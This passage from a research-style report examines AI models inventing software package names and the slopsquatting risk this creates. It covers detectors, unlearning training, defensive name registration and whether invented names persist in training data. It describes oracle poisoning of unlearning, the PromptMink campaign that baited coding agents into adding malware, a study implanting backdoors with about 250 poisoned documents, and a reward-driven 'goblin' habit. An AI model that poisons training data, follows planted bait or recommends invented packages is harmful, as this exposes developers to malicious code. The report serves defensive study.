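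The detector itself decided which answers were clean, so the 76% may not be the true share of answers free of invented names, though it is often described that way. The detector could have missed some inventions, and it wrongly rejected some real packages, such as Mozilla's `taskgraph`. The larger model succeeded on only 14 of the 85 requests it received. Raj and Sahu suspect that models from the same family make the same mistakes, so they recommend using a second model from a different company, though they did not test one.

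Much of the improvement came from reading the answers more carefully. In the first version, the small model ran out of attempts on 79% of the prompts. That fell to 57% once the detector stopped mistaking ordinary words for packages, and to about 30% after the researchers added the list of import names and updated some software. The three versions ran on overlapping but different sets of prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

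The second layer's statistical model did no better than a simple rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a GitHub link. The rule averaged 0.99 and the statistical model 0.98 on a score that combines missed inventions and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Each test contained only 2 to 12 invented names, so this difference means little. An attacker could add a GitHub link in a minute, and the researchers did not test that. They also warn that the detector may flag new, legitimate packages for months.

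Hillah and colleagues built a detector that gives each warning a probability, so that a team can block the worst cases and review the rest. Each rule starts with two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the probability that a flagged package is invented or belongs to an attacker is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The rule for recent packages with no named author starts with 3 and 7, which gives 30%. Each confirmed problem adds one to *a*, and each false alarm adds one to *b*.

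After 20 false alarms, that rule would give 3/30, or 10%. The rule for missing packages starts at 98 and 2, so the same 20 false alarms would lower it only from 98% to about 82%. This makes sense because a missing package is much stronger evidence than an empty author field. But the researchers chose the starting numbers for the metadata rules by judgement, without using data on real attacks.

The researchers tested the method on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. With only the registry rules, 95.6% of its warnings were correct, and it found 88.1% of the invented names. Adding the metadata rules produced ten more warnings, all about two recently published packages that nobody has shown to be malicious. Because both packages existed, these warnings counted as false alarms, and the share of correct warnings fell to 91.5%.

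The test can't show whether the detector catches slopsquatting. It counted a name as invented if it was missing from PyPI, so simply checking whether a name is on PyPI would score 100% by definition. A fair test would need packages that attackers had registered under invented names, and very few are known.

All 244 pieces of code with invented names came from 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, and many of those prompts told the model which library to use. The models invented no names in the 1,134 answers to more ordinary tasks. Hillah and colleagues conclude that invented imports are rare in realistic work. That may be too optimistic, because the ordinary tasks mostly call for well-known libraries, and Churilov found more invented names with a broader set of requests.

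Dangerous packages are also so rare that even an accurate detector of this kind can give mostly false warnings. In the earlier example, 960 of the 1,000 mentions were real packages and 0.4 were registered inventions. Suppose a detector catches every registered invention and wrongly flags just 1% of the real packages. It would give 9.6 false warnings and 0.4 correct ones, so only 4% of these warnings would be right. Developers would soon learn to ignore them. The low-confidence warnings are therefore better suited to prompting a short review than to blocking an installation.

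### Training a model to stop

The most direct defence is to change the model so that it stops inventing names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Ghostbusters* with a method called *adaptive unlearning*. The model answers coding requests and lists the packages it would use, and a program checks the names against a copy of PyPI's package list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely.

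The method treats each token according to where it appears. Training tries to reduce a total penalty, or *loss*:

total loss = loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + loss on all other text

The first part falls when the model gives real names a higher probability, and the second falls when it gives invented names a lower probability than the original model did. The third keeps the rest of the text close to what the original model would have written. The researchers found that without this third part, the model's coding ability collapsed and it sometimes wrote without stopping.

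The model trains on one set of its own answers several times before producing new ones. When a prompt no longer leads the model to invent names, the model rephrases it and the process continues. This keeps the model from merely learning to avoid certain names after certain sentences. Six rounds of rephrasing brought the rate of invented names down to 3.9%, while training on the original prompts alone left it above 10%.

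| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Average coding score before | Average coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder V2 Lite, 16B | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The reductions are large, at 88% and 78%, but the larger model lost about four points on the coding tests. The researchers suspect this happened because the model uses only a small part of its network for each token, which spreads the training signal thinly. A simpler method that only pushed the model away from invented names cut the smaller model's rate to 7.2% and left its coding score unchanged. That may be good enough for some uses, and it takes less effort.

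The test was also easier than "unseen prompts" suggests. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 requests chosen because they produced many inventions, and tested on two new variants of each, so the test tasks were close to the ones in training. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work on requests for completely different kinds of software, or on the much larger models that most programmers use.

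The method's main weakness is that it relies on the registry to determine which names are real. If an attacker registers an invented name before training, the program labels it as real, and the training makes the model recommend it more often. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning*, where the oracle is the program that labels the names. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake, and the model's measured rate of invention would fall.

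One recommended defence is to train the model on a copy of the package registry that someone has checked for packages attackers registered under invented names. Using an older copy would take less work and would leave out recent registrations, but the training would then treat new legitimate packages as inventions and teach the model to avoid them. Few invented names get registered, but an attacker who knew about the training could register the names the model invents most often.

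The training program also can't determine from the registry whether a package is suitable. In one example, the trained model replaced two invented names with `uvicorn`, a popular web server, and `wsgiref`, which is already part of Python and doesn't need to be installed. The program still counts `wsgiref` as a success because PyPI has a package with that name.

### Should someone register the names first?

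Defensive registration needs no cooperation from the model's maker and works as soon as the package is online. In Churilov's data, the 104 universal names appeared an average of 26 times each, while the other 2,178 invented names averaged fewer than two appearances. Registering the universal names that are still free could therefore remove a good share of the risk from the five models studied. Covering the rest would take about 21 times as many registrations.

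Those names come from only five models, each of which answered every prompt once. The older models in Spracklen and colleagues' 2024 study invented more than 205,000 different names. Registering a name is free, but somebody has to keep the accounts secure for years and respond when a real project wants one of the names. A security company can manage the 128 names that Aikido took on, but nobody could look after 205,000 by hand.

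The volunteer project SquatGuard has tried this on PyPI with names that begin with `mcp-`. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect AI models to other software.) SquatGuard's packages tell visitors that an AI hallucination may have sent them there. An organiser announced the project in the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, saying they wanted to act before attackers did and would welcome a solution run by an institution.

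Most of the replies were critical. One participant, who had tried something similar, said mass registration broke PyPI's rules and the organisers should ask the administrators to prohibit the names instead. Another pointed out that legitimate developers would now need the organisers' permission to use many `mcp-` names, and that an attacker might trick the organisers into handing one over. A third argued that the project would encourage beginners to trust whatever they install. The organisers replied that companies were already pushing beginners into risky habits, and that PyPI should protect beginners as well as educate them.

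The objection about permission is the strongest, because the project claimed names that real developers are likely to want. The objection about beginners is weaker, because few beginners will have heard of the placeholders, which can therefore hardly change their habits.

A placeholder can also make an invented name look legitimate. Once the name is registered, an existence check finds a real package, and adaptive unlearning would teach a model to recommend it. The description of *mcp-verify*, a similar placeholder, says that each package "attempts to clean up the agent environment", which suggests that the packages are not empty. A cautious developer would want to block software that changes an agent's environment without the user's request, even if its author meant well.

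| State of the invented name | What the install command does | What an existence check reports | Who keeps the name safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered | Fails | Missing | Nobody |
| Prohibited by the registry | Fails | Missing | The registry |
| Replaced by npm after malware | Installs a harmless placeholder | Exists | npm |
| Registered by a volunteer | Installs whatever the volunteer uploaded | Exists | The volunteer |

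Prohibiting the name is the best of these options where the registry will do it. The developer gets an error, other defences still treat the name as missing, and nobody has to trust a stranger. A legitimate project that wants the name can ask the registry to release it.

Defensive registration makes more sense when a name is already spreading and the registry is slow to respond, as with react-codeshift. Whoever registers the placeholder should include no code that runs, explain who they are and why they registered it, and name the real package if there is one. They should also ask the registry to prohibit the name before they give it up. On PyPI, deleting the placeholder without a prohibition would let anyone register the name, including an attacker.

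## Do invented names return in later training data?

Nobody seems to have shown that an invented package, method or feature name became more common in later models because it had got into their training data. It is reasonable to expect this, and OpenAI has documented a similar feedback loop with the word "goblin".

The loop has four steps: a model invents a name, people or agents publish it, the text enters a training set, and a model trained on that set produces the name more often than it otherwise would. Churilov and others have measured the first step, and react-codeshift, which spread through copied agent skills, is a clear example of the second. The third is very likely for text on public sites, but outsiders can rarely check it. The fourth is conjecture and is hard to test, because new models often invent the same names as old ones without having seen them in training data.

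### How much text models publish

Models now write a lot of public code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent pull requests (proposed changes to a project) on GitHub in late November 2026 and found signs of a coding agent in 17.8% of them. It also gives a figure of 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages and doesn't explain the difference, so the true share is uncertain.

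Declared use of models is lower in the projects that other software depends on most. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) scanned 5,682 repositories behind heavily used packages. The share of commits (saved sets of changes) that declared a model's involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures are minimums because many people use a model without saying so. They also count a one-line commit the same as a huge one, although *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those people write alone.

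Estimates of undeclared AI use rely on detectors of AI-written code. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained one on Python functions from 2018 and on AI-written versions of human code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites an estimate that models wrote 29–30% of US contributors' Python functions by the end of 2024. But detectors can be badly wrong. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026), they marked 82% of one project's code as probably AI-written for 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and only 70% for 2025.

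Even a reliable figure would be a poor guide to how many invented names get published, because people usually run code before they publish it, and an invented package stops the installation. A false name survives more easily in documentation or an agent skill, because the project works until somebody follows the instruction. Such files are becoming more common. By July 2026, 6.2% of the repositories in *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* contained instructions for coding agents, up from 0.07% in March 2025.

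Reviewers could catch some of the false names, but they don't see every change. Amplifying looked at 268 merged pull requests by agents, excluding small personal projects, and found that 56% had no human reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects as the volume of code grew.

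### From public pages to training sets

Some researchers now collect agents' work for training on purpose. *AgentPack* (Zi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1.8 million code changes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor's agent helped write between April and early October 2025. Models trained further on this collection edited code better than models trained on older collections of human changes, which gives other developers a good reason to use agents' work too.

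Zi and colleagues removed copies of third-party code from the changes and treated the chance that a person had reviewed them as an indirect sign of quality. The steps they describe for building the collection don't include checking that packages exist. Going by their file counts, roughly 1.7 million of the changed files were in Markdown, the usual format for documentation and agent skills, so an invented name in one of those files would probably have got through. (The name react-codeshift just missed its chance. The collection ends on 7 October 2025, ten days before the skills that contained it appeared on GitHub.)

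Even many copies of an invented name may add little to later training data, because people who build training sets often delete duplicates. An older study that Zi and colleagues cite found that up to 70% of the code on GitHub was duplicated. A strict filter could reduce the 237 repositories that mentioned react-codeshift to a few, since they all trace back to one source.

A model may not learn an invented name from only a handful of examples. In Jain and colleagues' study of cloud services, even GPT-4o did much worse with real methods that rarely appeared in public code than with common ones. The study tested methods, not packages, and the common methods may have been easier for other reasons, but the gap suggests that deleting duplicates from training data could determine whether a model learns an invented name at all.

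### Training on model output

Early studies examined whether whole models get worse, rather than what happens to a single false name. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the quality of the text declined. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original data and add the new text, which is closer to what happens on the web.

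If invented names behave like other text, rare ones would tend to disappear and those that models produce on nearly every run would survive. Models might also forget rare real packages and invent replacements for them. Neither paper tested this.

The best later evidence concerns a real word, "goblin", rather than an invented name. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the scoring system for that personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin".

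The habit of mentioning creatures then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found many creature words in the examples used to train GPT-5.5 and described a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples that strengthen the habit. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than the previous model did.

This happened inside one company, so the word didn't have to be published, collected from the web and kept by someone else's filters. OpenAI was also rewarding the word by mistake. Nobody deliberately rewards invented packages, and training that runs a model's code would penalise them. OpenAI didn't work out how much of the increase came from reusing answers and how much came from the reward. The case shows that a small verbal habit can pass from one model to the next, but this would be harder for an invented name.

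### When the name has become real

A later model that repeats an invented name may be right, because the name may since have become real. Instant added a method that models kept guessing, and Beads did the same with commands. A model that learns those names from current documentation is using them correctly, so counting its answers as a persistent error would be a mistake.

Other names exist as packages but don't do what the model described. Alibaba instructed people to install huggingface-cli while it was an empty package, and react-codeshift has been a placeholder since January 2026. If a model learned either name from old instructions and recommended it, the package would pass an existence check but the advice would still be bad. Researchers studying whether invented names persist therefore have to check what a package does as well as whether it exists.

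Invented names are easier to judge when nobody registers them, because any later model's recommendation of one is wrong. It then remains to determine whether the model learned the name from its training data or guessed it again.

### Will the mentions grow or die out?

Suppose each published mention of a name leads on average to *g* new mentions in the next training set and then drops out. After *n* rounds, 237 mentions become 237 × *gⁿ*. The values of *g* below are illustrations, since nobody has measured *g*.

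| Training set | Mentions if *g* = 0.5 | Mentions if *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 237 | 237 |
| Second | 118 | 284 |
| Third | 59 | 341 |
| Sixth | 7 | 590 |

Suppose that half of all mentions get through the filters, that each of these causes later models to write the name 20 extra times, and that 5% of those answers end up on a public page. Then *g* is 0.5 × 20 × 0.05 = 0.5. If agents publish more of their work and the share of answers that end up on a public page rises to 12%, *g* is 1.2.

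Copying skills without testing them raises *g*. Removing duplicates lowers it, and so does web search if it leads an agent to the right package. Error messages also lower *g*, because someone whose installation fails has a reason to correct the page. A defensive registration keeps attackers out, but it could also raise *g* by removing the error that would have exposed the mistake.

The formula doesn't account for old pages, which often stay online. If they remain in the training data but each leads to new mentions only once, the total for *g* = 0.5 climbs towards 474 instead of falling to zero. If they keep influencing every new model, the total can keep growing even at *g* = 0.5. The formula also ignores that growth must eventually slow, because once a model gives the name to everyone who asks, further mentions can't make it do so more often.

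The most important omission is that models can invent the name again. Suppose new guesses add 50 mentions in every round. With *g* = 0.5, the number of mentions settles at 100, and without feedback it settles at 50. An invented name could therefore stay in circulation for years just because each new model makes the same guess, so its persistence would not prove that the loop exists.

### Old libraries and new tools

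Models favour libraries that are already common. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The data-analysis library pandas, from 2010, appeared in answers to 58% of the tasks. Polars, a newer library with similar functions, never appeared, although its popularity was growing twice as fast. When the models started a web server project, 88% of their answers used Flask and 9% used the newer FastAPI.

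Twist and colleagues warn that as people publish code written by models, later models could be trained on even more code that uses the old libraries, making new tools harder to discover. But the study tested each model once and did not measure change over time.

The preference isn't permanent, either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI in 48% of its web server answers and Flask in 39%, while five of the other seven models never used FastAPI. All eight models are now old, and the paper cites early evidence that coding agents choose from a wider range. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025) reports that developers' preferences among languages are shifting as they adopt AI tools, but this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

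An invented name can compete with a new library. A model that hasn't learned about the library may make up a plausible name instead, and tutorials that repeat that name leave out the real tool. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* argues that developers who work through a model have less direct contact with the projects it draws on, so the library's maker may be slow to find out. Package publishers therefore have a strong incentive to write for models as well as for programmers.

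### Writing for models on purpose

Attackers seem to have done so already. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes PromptMink, a malware campaign that the security company ReversingLabs attributes to a North Korean group. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages. Some were working cryptocurrency tools that contained no malicious code but depended on other packages that stole credentials. When npm removed one of the malicious packages, the attackers replaced it, and the working tools kept their reputation.

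In February 2026, a commit co-authored by Claude Opus added the bait to a crypto-trading agent. Pezo thinks the attackers wrote their boastful documentation mainly for coding agents, and points out that they could test it on a model before publishing it. That is an advantage over deceiving people, who are harder to test on in advance.

In PromptMink, the attackers chose the names and published the packages themselves, so it is not evidence that invented names persist. It doesn't show any effect of training either, because an agent looking for a suitable package could have read the documentation on the same day. The commit alone also doesn't show whether Claude or the developer picked the package.

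*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase came before gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, and the models then wrote gibberish whenever they saw the phrase. About the same number was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

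Learning to suggest react-codeshift from the 237 repositories that mentioned it would be much harder for a model than learning the trigger phrase from those 250 documents. The trigger phrase had no ordinary use, so the rest of the training data contained no other response to it, whereas many pages about updating React code name the real tools. The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, while a company's filters might remove nearly all the copied skills. Finally, reacting to a secret phrase is a different behavior from giving a false name in answer to an ordinary question.

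### A before-and-after test

A direct test would compare models trained before and after the date an invented name was first published. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a package, method or feature name.

The closest evidence concerns a nonsense term in scientific papers, "vegetative electron microscopy". It arose when software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined words from neighbouring columns. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, gave models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the term, GPT-3 consistently did, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

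This is good evidence that a published error can enter a model and stay in later ones. But the error came from a scanning program, not a language model. GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so the date of the training data was not the only difference between them. Since the prompts came from the damaged papers, the test shows that the models could recall the term, not that they would use it without such prompts.

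The package name react-codeshift, which first appeared on 17 October 2025, is an obvious candidate for testing this. But later training data will also include the placeholder package and articles explaining that the name was invented, so a model might learn to avoid it.

The list of universal names that Churilov accidentally published in April 2026 offers a better comparison. The study compared those names with similar ones that stayed private to see whether publication led people to register them. The same two groups could show whether publication leads models to repeat the names.

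In a made-up example, the published names appear in 4% of answers from models trained before April and 4.5% of answers from models trained afterwards, while the private names go from 3% to 2%. The rate for published names rose by 0.5 percentage points and the rate for private names fell by 1, so the estimated effect of publication is 1.5 points. Looking only at the published names would give an estimate of 0.5 points.

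One weakness of the comparison is that Churilov selected the names from a single answer per prompt. Some will have made the list by luck, so even the same models would probably produce them less often a second time. The older models should therefore answer the prompts again too, if they are still available. Another weakness is that the list reached few people and presented the names as inventions, whereas a tutorial or a skill presents them as real. A finding of no effect would therefore be weak evidence about names that spread the way react-codeshift did.

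The prompts must not contain the invented names. *Refusing the Impossible* found that models usually go along with a made-up package that a user names, so accepting a name from the prompt doesn't show that a model learned it in training. The models should also have no web search or skill files, since either could supply the name during the test.

Comparing invented names with real methods from the same period would be useful. *LibEvoBench* (2026) tests what models know about each version of a library, and separates correct calls from plausible but wrong ones. If a real method and an invented name appeared on about the same number of pages, and a new model has learned the real method but doesn't produce the invented name, the number of mentions doesn't fully explain the difference.

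A laboratory experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could train several small models on the same data, but add 10, 100 or 1,000 pages recommending a made-up package to some of the training sets. The added pages would be either exact copies or reworded versions of each other. This would measure the fourth link directly and show how much duplicates matter. It would not give a value for *g*, which also depends on how much of the models' output people publish.
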